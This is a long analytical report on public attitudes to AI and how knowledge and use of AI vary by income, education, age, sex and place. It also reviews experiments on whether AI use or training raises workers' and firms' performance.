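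Pew's February 2026 survey allows a more direct check because Gottfried and colleagues split the answers by how much people had heard about AI. Among those who had heard a lot, 39 per cent expected AI to harm society over 20 years and 20 per cent expected it to help. Among those who had heard a little, 41 per cent expected harm and 13 per cent expected help. Those who had heard nothing were the least negative, with 25 per cent expecting harm, but half of them weren't sure and there were only 127 of them.

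If hearing a lot about AI changes people's minds, and all adults came to think like those who have already heard a lot, the share expecting a positive effect would rise from 16 to 20 per cent and the share expecting a negative one would fall from 40 to 39. That would close about a tenth of the gap with Pew's experts.

Using AI seems to matter more than hearing about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and grouped them by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it many times or almost daily, and light users once to a few times. The figures on medical research come from the survey's earlier round in February and March.

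| View of AI's effects over ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the United States | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Bad for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Good for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful than non-users about medicine and the country in general, but just as worried about jobs and privacy. Most heavy users (63 per cent) also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, slightly fewer than among non-users (71 per cent).

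Some of the difference in general outlook must come from people who dislike AI choosing not to use it, though it's unclear from the survey how much. The figures on jobs and privacy are harder to explain by lack of experience. If people worried about their jobs because they had never seen what AI does, those who use it almost every day should worry less.

### People who know less can be keener to use AI

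Whether people have heard of AI or used it is a poor measure of what they know about it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge and found that those who knew less were generally more willing to use AI. Of 301 online participants asked to guess the result, 64 per cent expected people who knew more to want to use AI more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about it.

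In one of their seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test, saw an essay that ChatGPT had written, and rated how they would use such a tool for four assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Students with ten more right answers typically gave ratings about half a point lower. In another study, 1,006 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and region, said whether they would prefer a person or an AI system to do jobs such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Again, those with lower scores were more open to AI.

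Tully and colleagues think AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks a joke requires a sense of humour may be amazed that a machine can write one, while someone who knows about language models is less impressed. Consistent with this, low scorers agreed more often with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry." In the last study the pattern reversed, with better-informed people keener on AI, for tasks that people didn't think required human qualities.

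Their study of countries provides weaker evidence. It found that people were less favourable to AI products in countries with more AI expertise, but the researchers measured expertise using indicators such as job titles and programming activity, which show little about what ordinary citizens know. The link also shrank by about 40 per cent once they allowed for differences in human development.

Inouzhe Valdes (2026, *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*) reanalysed data from the one study that asked about actual use, in which 401 online workers reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. He confirmed the overall result but found that it came mostly from less common tools, such as image generators and meditation apps. People who scored one standard deviation higher had about a third lower odds of having tried one of these. For writing assistants such as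 ChatGPT, he found no reliable link after allowing for age, income and similar factors, though most of his models showed a significant one with the original study's controls.

Careless answers may also have contributed to the link between low test scores and greater reported use. Most people had never used the less common tools, so someone clicking at random would appear to use them more than most and would also do badly on the test. Tully and colleagues turned away people who failed an attention check at the start of this study, which should have reduced the problem.

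By contrast, *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, which reports a survey in Singapore, lists several studies in which people who knew more were more accepting. In one, covering several Arab countries, people who did better on questions about AI were more willing to use it in medicine. Some of the other studies relied on people rating their own knowledge, though. The effect of knowledge on willingness to use AI probably depends on the tool and the task, so no single result is strong evidence about the public as a whole.

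Willingness to use AI is also different from approval of its effects. In one study, Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 people whether they feared, for example, that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete. People who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more fearful, even though they were also slightly more interested in AI products. This is direct evidence linking ignorance to fear, but the link is small. The published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.11, so someone who knows less than average has roughly a 54 per cent chance of being more fearful than average.

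Young adults show the same split between use and approval. Two-thirds of Americans under 30 use chatbots, a larger share than in any other age group, yet they were also the most likely (48 per cent) to expect AI to harm society in Pew's February survey.

### Factual mistakes and different expectations

Some disagreements between experts and the public are about forecasts that will turn out right or wrong. In 2024, 62 per cent of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The typical expert answered 2030, the typical superforecaster 2028 and the typical member of the public 2037.

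If the public is wrong in these cases, it is underestimating how fast AI is improving. Someone who learned the true pace would have more reason to worry about their job. Asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, the public typically answered 3 hours and the experts only slightly more, at 3.4 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

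In Pew's survey, 64 per cent of the public and 39 per cent of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. It is too early to know which group is right. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public, and found much larger differences within each group than between them. The experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Even someone who knew exactly what AI could do would still have to judge its economic effects, which economists haven't agreed on.

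People can also agree about AI's total effect but expect different shares of it. If AI made a country 10 per cent richer and all the gain went to a fifth of the population, an AI researcher in that fifth and a cashier outside it could both predict this correctly, but only the researcher would say that AI will be good for her. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 76 per cent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public.

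The same pattern appears between rich and poor. In February 2026, 34 per cent of upper-income Americans expected AI to affect them positively and 24 per cent negatively, compared with 17 and 32 per cent of lower-income Americans. Upper-income people had also heard more about AI, so the effects of income and knowledge are hard to separate. But people who had heard a lot and people who had heard a little were equally likely to expect harm to themselves (31 per cent each), which suggests that income affects expectations regardless of how much people have heard.

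None of these questions is directly about whether AI's benefits will be shared. The closest ones are about the motives of companies and the reliability of government. *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (CBS News, 2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults in which large majorities thought AI companies were promoting AI to gain power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities thought the companies also wanted to advance science and medicine. Two-thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately, including a majority at every level of education.

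Experts share much of this distrust. In 2024, 53 per cent of them had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, compared with 62 per cent of the public. Six in ten university experts had doubts about companies, the same share as among the public in 2026. Explaining how a language model works would do little to change these opinions, because they are about the government and companies.

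### Who gets heard when governments make the rules

Knowledge may matter more for people's influence on AI policy than for their opinions. In February and March, only 1 per cent of Annenberg's respondents had no view on whether the government had regulated AI too much, too little or about right. But 33 per cent weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, including 42 per cent of non-users and 28 per cent of heavy users. Many people who want more regulation therefore couldn't tell a legislator who should do it, and would find the details of a bill even harder to judge.

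Companies can pay people to work on those details. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. The number of meetings is a crude measure of influence, and the law passed despite opposition from parts of the industry. But officials who learn about AI mainly from companies will hear from experts who trust companies more than university experts do, judging by Pew's survey.

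Citizens' panels are meant to give people influence whatever their prior knowledge. Organisers choose members by lot, brief them and give them time to question specialists before they make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, with 60 members meeting over three weekends. By then negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act, so the panel could advise only on what came next.

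Governments might choose different policies depending on whether they listen to economists or the public. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a study by Karger and colleagues, economists and the public gave similar odds of substantial AI progress by 2030 (61 and 59 per cent). But 57 per cent of the public wanted the government to guarantee jobs, compared with 14 per cent of economists. Economists preferred retraining. They may know more about the costs of a job guarantee, but they are also less likely to need one, and a survey can't separate the two reasons.

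## Whether knowledge and use follow income and education

Researchers have found that richer and better educated people in the United States, Europe and South Korea use AI more and say they know more about it. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from each of income, education and occupation, or whether the gaps are growing.

### Income

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues grouped people by family income, adjusted for household size and local prices. For a household of three, "lower income" meant less than about $51,900 a year and "upper income" more than about $155,600.

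| | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 41% | 49% | 66% |
| Have heard a lot about AI | 44% | 47% | 60% |
| Have heard a lot about chatbots | 36% | 44% | 59% |
| Have heard nothing about chatbots | 20% | 10% | 4% |

Lower- and middle-income people had heard similar amounts about AI in general, and only upper-income people had clearly heard more. The three groups differed more on chatbots. Age probably explains some of this difference, because retired people often have modest incomes and 30 per cent of Americans aged 65 or over had heard nothing about chatbots.

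### Education and jobs

Ford and Ford (*Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, 2026) analysed answers from 7,209 adults in the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey about whether anyone in their household had used an AI tool in the past two months. The share who said yes was 42 per cent among people who had never been to college, 55 per cent among those with some college, 71 per cent among those with a bachelor's degree and 80 per cent among those with a graduate degree. The share also rose with income, from 39 per cent of people in households on less than $25,000 to 76 per cent of those in households on $150,000 or more.

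Ford and Ford then compared people who were alike in age, sex, race, income, whether they worked from home and whether they lived in a city. Those with a graduate degree were still 26 percentage points more likely to report using AI than those who had never been to college. When education was held equal instead of income, people in the richest households were 21 points more likely to report using AI than people in the poorest, though income made no clear difference below $50,000. Among people who used AI, those with graduate degrees used it for about 25% more purposes than those without any college, while income mattered little except at the top.

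Ford and Ford conclude that the gap is mainly one of skills and education, and that subsidies like those governments used to spread broadband would do little to close it. Their figures on the number of uses support this. But a 21-point difference between rich and poor people with the same education is too large to dismiss, and the survey didn't record which version of a tool people had. Cost may affect whether people get the most capable agents more than whether they use AI at all.

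People's jobs may explain much of the apparent effect of education or income. In the Census data, 80 per cent of people who worked from home reported AI use, compared with 52 per cent of everyone else. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that use among South Korean workers rose steeply with both education and income. It suggests that high earners use generative AI more because they are concentrated in office work, where it is most useful. Service, sales and manual workers used it much less.

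Chatbot use also varies with what people do online at home. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used records of web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households. It scored each household by how much of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites that did things a chatbot can do. Households that scored one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. This somewhat supports Evans's objection that many people don't use chatbots much because they have little need for them.

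But jobs and needs don't explain everything. Humlum and Vestergaard, whom Blank and colleagues cite, surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots are useful and found that women and lower earners were less likely to have started using ChatGPT.

Fewer researchers have broken down knowledge of AI by income and education than have done so for its use. Li and colleagues found that education predicted knowledge of AI among 965 American adults. A July 2026 survey by the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, *Nebraska Snapshot shows AI awareness differs by age, education, income*, found that 47 per cent of Nebraskans had heard or read a lot about AI, almost the same as Pew's national figure.

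### What Wang's study can and can't show

The study of 10,087 American adults by Sai Wang and colleagues, published in *Information, Communication & Society* in 2026, is one of the largest on this question. According to Ford and Ford, its data come from a 2022 Pew survey. Pew's published trends show that from 12 to 18 December that year, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, it asked people how often they interacted with AI. If Wang's team used that survey, as seems likely, most respondents would have been thinking of things like voice assistants and film recommendations.

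Wang's team measured whether people could recognise AI in everyday settings (awareness), how much they felt they knew about it (familiarity), and how often they said they interacted with it (use). People with more education or income scored higher on all three, and use was more closely tied to education than to income.

The measure of use is crude because its lowest answer was "less often" than several times a week, which grouped people who never used AI with people who used it once a week. Ford and Ford also object that the analysis treated the answers as evenly spaced numbers, as though the step from "several times a week" to "about once a day" were the same size as the step from "several times a day" to "almost constantly". They think the direction of the results may still be right, and their own newer figures also show education mattering at least as much as income.

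The study surveyed people at a single point in time, so it can't show what causes what. Schooling may teach people things that help them notice and use AI. Graduates may also get jobs where employers supply it, or curious people may be more likely both to go to university and to try new technology. People who feel informed are better at recognising AI, but this may be because noticing AI often makes people feel informed. Separating these explanations would take an experiment or a survey that followed the same people for years.

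Wang's survey was done only once, so it also can't show that a gap is growing. The press release's headline cites experts who warn that AI is "increasing social inequality", which is a reasonable worry, but the survey doesn't establish it.

### Age and sex

AI use varies more with age than with income. In Pew's survey, 66 per cent of adults under 30 used chatbots, as did 61 per cent of people aged 30 to 49, 42 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 23 per cent of those 65 or over. In the European Union in 2025, 63.8 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the past three months, compared with 32.7 per cent of everyone aged 16 to 74.

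This complicates the idea that AI use follows wealth, because young adults usually own much less than their parents. Their advantage would take years to show up in wealth statistics, if it ever did.

Seventy per cent of Asian Americans used chatbots, compared with 46 to 49 per cent of White, Black and Hispanic adults. The difference remained when Pew allowed for gender, age, income and education, though it interviewed Asian adults only in English.

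Men and women were almost equally likely to use chatbots (50 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women), but 27 per cent of men used them daily, compared with 20 per cent of women. Men were also more likely to have heard a lot about AI (55 to 41 per cent) and to be extremely or very confident in using chatbots (22 to 15 per cent). Pew republished these findings from the February survey in October as *The Gender Gap in AI*.

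Men's answers may exaggerate their lead, since more men than women claimed to know of the invented AI executives in the Shorenstein Center's survey. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) combines a survey of more than 5,000 adults with records of what people did on their computers. Women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no statistically significant difference in whether men and women had ever used it. However, among people who did use AI, men spent 4.6 per cent of their browsing time on it and women 2.9 per cent, so the gap in how much men and women use it seems to be real.

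Employers may be part of the reason. Employed women were less likely than men to report access to AI training, mentors or encouragement to use AI at work. Men and women who had this support used AI more.

The gap between the sexes varies with age, at least in Italy. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* estimates that women aged 18 to 34 were 5 percentage points less likely than men to have adopted generative AI, and women aged 65 or over 17 percentage points less likely. Respondents chose to take part in the survey, so the size of the gaps may not hold for all Italians.

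### How to measure a gap

In Pew's 2026 figures, 41 per cent of lower-income people and 66 per cent of upper-income people use chatbots. To show the arithmetic, this example uses invented shares of 10 and 30 per cent for a few years earlier.

| Measure | 10% against 30% | 41% against 66% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 20 points | 25 points | Larger |
| Ratio of users (richer to poorer) | 3.0 | 1.6 | Smaller |
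| Ratio of non-users (poorer to richer) | 1.3 | 1.7 | Larger |
| Ratio of odds | 3.9 | 2.8 | Smaller |

The odds are the share who use something divided by the share who don't, so a group with 66 per cent users has odds of 66/34, or about 1.9. Statisticians often compare groups by the ratio of their odds because it stays the same whether they count users or non-users, while the ratio of the shares changes, as the table shows.

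Part of the fall in the ratio of users was inevitable, because once 41 per cent of the poorer group use the technology, the ratio can't exceed about 2.4, even if everyone in the richer group uses it. The gap in percentage points also depends on timing, as in the earlier example of the S-shaped curve.

The difference in percentage points is usually the most useful measure for questions about money. If using AI is worth $1,000 a year to each user, the average gain in the example rises from $100 to $410 per person in the poorer group and from $300 to $660 in the richer one. The gap between the groups grows from $200 to $250, even though the poorer group's gain more than quadruples. But this calculation assumes that every user gains equally, which is unlikely if some use AI all day and others once a month.

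The gap between groups can also be measured in time. In surveys by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 50 per cent of Americans with no more than a high-school education used AI in their personal lives in November 2025. People with some college had reached that level about seven months earlier, in April, by which time graduates had already passed it.

Watanabe compared each country's use of generative AI with its use of the internet in the year when a similar share of its population was online. In Spain, 38 per cent of people used generative AI in 2025, including 51 per cent of those with higher education and 20 per cent of those with the least schooling. In 2003, when 37 per cent of Spaniards were online, 71 per cent of those with higher education and 15 per cent of those with the least schooling used the internet. Across the 16 countries that could be compared, the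 typical gap between the two groups was 29 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet.

The comparison probably makes AI's spread look more equal than it is. It leaves out Germany, France, Sweden and other countries that took up the internet early, because their internet use was already too high when the records began. The mix of education levels has also changed since the 2000s. When Watanabe adjusted for this in the seven or eight countries where it was possible, the AI gap was only about 10 points smaller than the internet gap. The result was even less certain when measured as a ratio of users.

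Measuring by completed education also misclassifies people who are still at school. In Czechia, Estonia, Lithuania and Latvia, people with the least schooling used generative AI more than the average person, probably because many of them were teenagers still at school. Across the European Union, 49 per cent of people with high education used generative AI in 2025, compared with 26 per cent of those with medium and 22 per cent of those with low education. Because the low-education group includes students, the gap between adults who have finished their education is probably wider than these figures suggest.

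### Which gaps are closing

The gap between men and women in whether they use AI at all has narrowed. Men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot in August 2024, and 3 points more likely to use one in February 2026. Pew changed its question between the two surveys, from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever use one, but there is no obvious reason this would have affected men and women differently.

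NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) has answers to the same questions from April and November 2025, so several gaps can be compared over time. The figures are the shares of people who used AI at least occasionally.

| Groups compared | April 2025 | November 2025 | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, personal use | 55% and 43% | 67% and 58% | 12 to 9 | 1.3 to 1.2 |
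| Men and women, at work | 48% and 34% | 61% and 49% | 14 to 12 | 1.4 to 1.2 |
| Graduates and people with no college, personal use | 59% and 39% | 78% and 50% | 20 to 28 | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| Graduates and people with no college, at work | 58% and 27% | 74% and 38% | 31 to 36 | 2.1 to 1.9 |
| Ages 18–29 and 60 or over, personal use | 54% and 36% | 73% and 50% | 18 to 23 | 1.5 to 1.5 |

The education gap in personal use widened both in percentage points and as a ratio. At work, it grew in points but shrank as a ratio, as in the invented example. The gap in personal use between the youngest and oldest groups also grew, by five points. NORC describes the age gap as narrowing, and workers aged 45 to 59 did catch up with those under 30.

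These changes could be due to chance. Each round had about 1,100 respondents, so each education group probably had a few hundred. With groups that small, a gap would have to change by roughly ten points before sampling error became an unlikely explanation, and none of the gaps in the table changed that much. The figures for people with no college also fluctuated, with use at work rising from 27 to 43 per cent by August and then falling to 38. The safest reading is that the education gap didn't close in 2025.

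Blank and colleagues, with a much larger sample and a longer record, found that richer and younger households took up ChatGPT faster than poorer and older ones, and that these gaps kept widening from its release to the end of 2024. Their data leave out phones, which may be the main way some poorer households go online. The S-shaped curve also predicts widening gaps in the early years of any technology, so the widening doesn't show whether poorer households will catch up later.

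There are fewer figures on whether the gaps in how often and how well people use AI are closing. Pew found that 27 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women use chatbots daily, but it has no earlier figure for comparison, and the Shorenstein Center's browsing figures cover a single period. These gaps can clearly persist when the gap in whether people use AI at all has almost gone.

Education also affects what people do with AI. Ford and Ford describe a study by Bassignana and colleagues, who surveyed 1,000 British and American adults and collected 6,482 of their real requests to chatbots. People of higher status used chatbots more often and more for writing, programming and data analysis, while those of lower status asked more about entertainment and general knowledge. Access alone may not remove these differences, since Cruces et al. found that better educated people used AI somewhat more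 effectively even when everyone had the same tool. Anthropic's figures on experienced users are limited evidence that people learn by using AI. If they do, differences in how often people use it could matter more for earnings than whether they use it at all.

### Differences between places

Anthropic tracks Claude use in each place relative to its working-age population. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of the total from the five American states with the highest use per person fell from 30 to 24 per cent. If all states used Claude equally, any five would have about 10 per cent.

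In January 2026 Anthropic estimated that the states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years. By March it had revised this to five to nine years because the gap was closing more slowly. A forecast that changes this much after one more round of data is a weak basis for planning, though the gap closes in both estimates.

Among countries, the trend is the opposite. The 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share from 45 to 48 per cent. Anthropic's figures cover only its own product, so a country's share can fall because people there prefer ChatGPT. But *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* cites Microsoft research that also found a widening adoption gap between richer and poorer parts of the world. Ford and Ford cite an analysis of web traffic in which less than 1 per cent of visits to ChatGPT came from low-income countries.

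Comparing only people who already use AI can hide this gap. Anthropic found that users in some poorer countries do more complex work with Claude than users in richer ones, probably because the few people who use it there are mostly technical specialists. The same problem affects OpenAI's comparison of paying subscribers. As AI spreads, more casual users take it up and the average task becomes simpler. Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 per cent of all conversations on Claude's consumer service between November 2025 and February 2026.

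*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* cites research in which people in lower-income regions were more likely to imagine using AI to learn and to start a business, while those in richer countries were more likely to imagine using it to organise or change their own lives. This suggests that poorer users don't necessarily want AI for less productive purposes.

Within China, knowledge of AI differs greatly between town and country. *精准施策，弥合人工智能素养鸿沟* (颜 and 胡, 2026), an article in the newspaper Guangming Daily, reports that 22.0 per cent of rural residents said they knew nothing at all about AI, compared with 8.3 per cent of urban residents, in a national survey of science literacy among people aged 18 to 69. Rural residents were about 2.7 times as likely to say they knew nothing, but urban residents were only 1.2 times as likely to say they knew something (91.7 against 78.0 per cent),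 although the gap is 13.7 percentage points on both measures.

Rural residents were also nearly twice as likely as urban ones to say they had never used AI, though only 9.7 per cent of them said so. More people therefore reported knowing nothing about AI than never having used it, which makes sense when AI is built into ordinary phone apps. Similarly, only 13.4 per cent of Chinese industrial workers said they understood AI, but 66.2 per cent said they could use it skilfully. Among students the figures were 36.9 and 74.4 per cent, so the two groups differed much less in self-rated skill than in self-rated understanding.

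All these answers are self-ratings. The difference between town and country may partly reflect age, because many younger Chinese people have left the countryside to work in cities, and 33.2 per cent of respondents over 60 said they knew nothing about AI. The survey also excluded people over 69, who probably know least.

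## Whether knowing more about AI raises earnings

Richer and better educated people use AI more, so AI users would earn more than non-users on average even if AI did nothing for their pay. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether AI affects pay. They can test whether it affects how well people work by choosing at random who gets AI or who learns about it.

Comparing the pay of chatbot users and non-users can be misleading. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, including accountants, marketing staff and teachers, and matched their answers to official pay records. In late 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. Users without encouragement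 earned about 4 per cent more. But both groups already earned that much more before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots can't have caused the difference.

Economists had met this problem before, with computers. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that Americans who used computers at work earned 10 to 15 per cent more than similar people who didn't, which suggested that computer skills raised pay. Four years later John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium among Germans who used pencils at work. The pencils presumably didn't raise their pay, and people with better-paid jobs were more likely to work at a desk.

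### Teaching companies where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing what knowledge about AI is worth by itself. It involved 515 young companies in a three-month online programme at INSEAD, a business school. Every company got about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools, and weekly three-hour lessons on techniques such as building agents. The only difference was a one-hour weekly workshop, in which 260 companies, picked at random, studied general business methods, such as how to test an idea on customers, while the other 255 studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI.

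Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes some of these cases, including FazeShift, which collects payments that customers owe to businesses. A clerk would normally do this in eight steps, moving between a spreadsheet, accounting software and a bank's website. FazeShift's software does all eight steps and passes only the unusual cases to a person.

The companies that studied such cases found 8.8 uses for AI on average, 44 per cent more than the 6.1 found by the others. They completed 12 per cent more tasks, were 18 per cent more likely to gain paying customers and took in 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5 per cent less money from investors and no more staff than the others.

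The researchers call the obstacle the "mapping problem". A company can have good AI tools and skilled users and still not know where the tools would be most valuable. It tends to start with obvious tasks, such as drafting emails, which may do little for the company as a whole. Nielsen gives the example of a job with ten steps that each take a tenth of the time. If AI doubles the speed of one step, the job takes 5 per cent less time. If AI made that step instantaneous, the job would take 10 per cent less time. To save more, the company has to use AI in several steps or remove some steps.

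*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that one company in the programme built a system for bidding on contracts without hiring any technical staff. The system sorted the contracts, checked that bids met the rules and set the prices. The company's revenue went from zero to $40,000 in ten weeks.

### How the companies' gains were spread

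The revenue gains were very uneven and were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so the most successful companies in the trained group earned much more than the most successful companies in the other group. Average revenue can rise even when most companies gain nothing. Suppose five of ten companies earn nothing, four earn $1,000 each and one earns $20,000. If training raises the last company's revenue to $41,600 and changes nothing else, average revenue is 1.9 times as high, but the other nine companies have gained nothing.

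*The Mapping Problem*, a post on the blog thinkingaides, cites a chart in the paper in which 46.6 per cent of the trained companies had any revenue, against 48.1 per cent of the others. If these figures are from the end of the programme, as seems likely, the training helped some companies earn much more but didn't help more companies start earning. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that more of the trained companies had paying customers.

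The training widened the differences between companies, but those that did best were not mainly the ones that had been ahead at the start. According to Nielsen, the gains didn't depend on whether the founders had technical backgrounds, and companies that already had customers or revenue did not gain much more than the rest.

The experiment has weaknesses as a test of knowledge. According to the plan set out in advance in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), the workshops would explicitly encourage companies to use AI throughout their business, so some of the effect may come from encouragement rather than knowledge. The plan also listed revenue as a secondary outcome, after the number of uses, an index of progress and whether the company survived for six months. Researchers who measure many outcomes are more likely to find a large difference in one of them by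 chance.

Buteau, who summarises the paper, notes that the companies reported some of the data themselves, and that ten weeks is too short to show whether the gains would keep growing. He also mentions an estimate that each extra use of AI raised revenue by 26 per cent. This restates the main result, because 2.7 extra uses at 26 per cent each multiply revenue by about 1.9. The estimate assumes that the workshops affected revenue only by increasing the number of uses, which is doubtful if they also changed which uses companies chose.

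Even with these problems, the experiment is good evidence that knowing where to use AI can be worth money to people who already have it and know how to operate it. The gains went to small companies whose founders could quickly change how everyone worked. A bank employee might learn the same lesson but lack the authority to act on it.

### Where weaker workers gained most

Most of the early experiments on generative AI found skill compression, meaning that the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers narrowed when both used AI. The best known followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Cruces et al. report that the agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. The gain was 30 to 34 per cent for new or less skilled agents, and small for the most experienced.

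The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so experienced agents gained little from being shown what they already did. This result is from before ChatGPT, when such systems could do little more than suggest replies.

In 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group took part in a similar test with tasks that the AI could do well. The half who had performed worse at the start improved the quality of their work by about 43 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the better half. If a weaker consultant had scored 4 without AI and a stronger one 6, those gains would take them to 5.7 and 7.0. The stronger consultant's lead would shrink from 50 per cent to 23 per cent.

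Cruces et al. ran a newer test in Argentina in late 2025, with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied several documents and wrote a reply that explained the cause and proposed a solution. AI raised the scores of the less educated group by 1.24 standard deviations and those of the more educated group by 0.83, closing three-quarters of the gap between them.

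The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked everyone about the problem they had just worked on. The less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who hadn't, so they had learned something. But they were again behind the more educated group, by 0.20. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot wrote good replies whether or not they made much effort, but they did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard. A person using AI could therefore look competent while understanding little of the answer, as some of the junior patent lawyers in the experiment by Autor and colleagues may have done.

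The evidence on programmers is less consistent. Cui et al. combined trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26 per cent. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers used the assistant more and gained more from it.

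Daniotti and colleagues, whose study Cruces et al. describe, found the reverse among more than 160,000 developers. The gains went mainly to experienced developers, with little sign of any benefit to beginners. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so it is weaker evidence of cause. But the assistant in the trials was an older tool that only suggested how to complete a piece of code. Beginners may have gained more from it because a suggested line is easier to judge than a whole program.

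### Where stronger people gained most

The clearest case of AI widening a gap comes from Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 people who ran small businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. Half got unlimited use of a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp, and the others got a business guide, which almost nobody used. The researchers asked both groups about their revenue and profits over the next two months.

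On average, the adviser had no clear effect on business performance. But it improved performance by about 15 per cent among entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing better than the median, and reduced it by about 8 per cent among the rest. The researchers had said in advance that they would compare these two groups, so they are unlikely to have found this pattern by searching through the data.

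Both groups asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to act on it. The average entrepreneur got nearly two dozen suggestions, and the groups differed in which ones they chose. Weaker entrepreneurs were more likely to take generic advice, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising, and these changes lose money if the business doesn't need them. Stronger ones picked changes that suited their business. One began using a detergent that car-wash customers wanted, and others found ways to get power during blackouts.

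This explanation is less certain than the main result because it comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers. The study also used an older AI model. A current one would probably gather more information about the business before suggesting lower prices, which might help weaker entrepreneurs avoid some of the bad choices. But it still couldn't determine whether customers on that street would pay more.

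The same thing can happen within one group of workers. The study of consultants included a task that looked similar to the others but was beyond the AI's ability. According to *Verified, not generated*, consultants who used AI on it were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked alone. This mistake is easy to make when an AI system is excellent at most tasks, because people have less reason to check its work.

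### Skill with AI itself

In the Kenyan experiment, strength meant skill at business, while in Anand and Idan's experiment with students it meant skill at prompting ChatGPT and checking its answers.

In Anand and Idan's study of 179 students, those with good and bad grades gained similar amounts from ChatGPT. The gap between them didn't measurably grow or shrink, so the figures don't support Anand and Idan's claim that ChatGPT reduced it. With so few students, a modest effect in either direction would have been hard to detect.

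They also found that skill with AI mattered most to students who knew little about the subject. Beginners who were good at using ChatGPT gained more than anyone else, while beginners who were bad at it gained much less, even though they had just as much to learn. A beginner who uses ChatGPT well can ask for an explanation, notice that it makes no sense and ask again, while someone without that habit may just read the first answer and move on.

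Students' preference for studying with ChatGPT correlated only weakly (0.26) with their skill in using it. Some students who preferred it used it badly, and some skilled users preferred lectures or studying with friends. An employer who gave AI tools only to the people who asked for them would therefore miss some of the people who would use them best.

Anthropic's comparison of experienced and newer Claude users provides larger but weaker evidence on skill. Conversations with the experienced users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, partly because they brought different tasks. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users doing the same narrow kind of task, and was about 4 points when it also allowed for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

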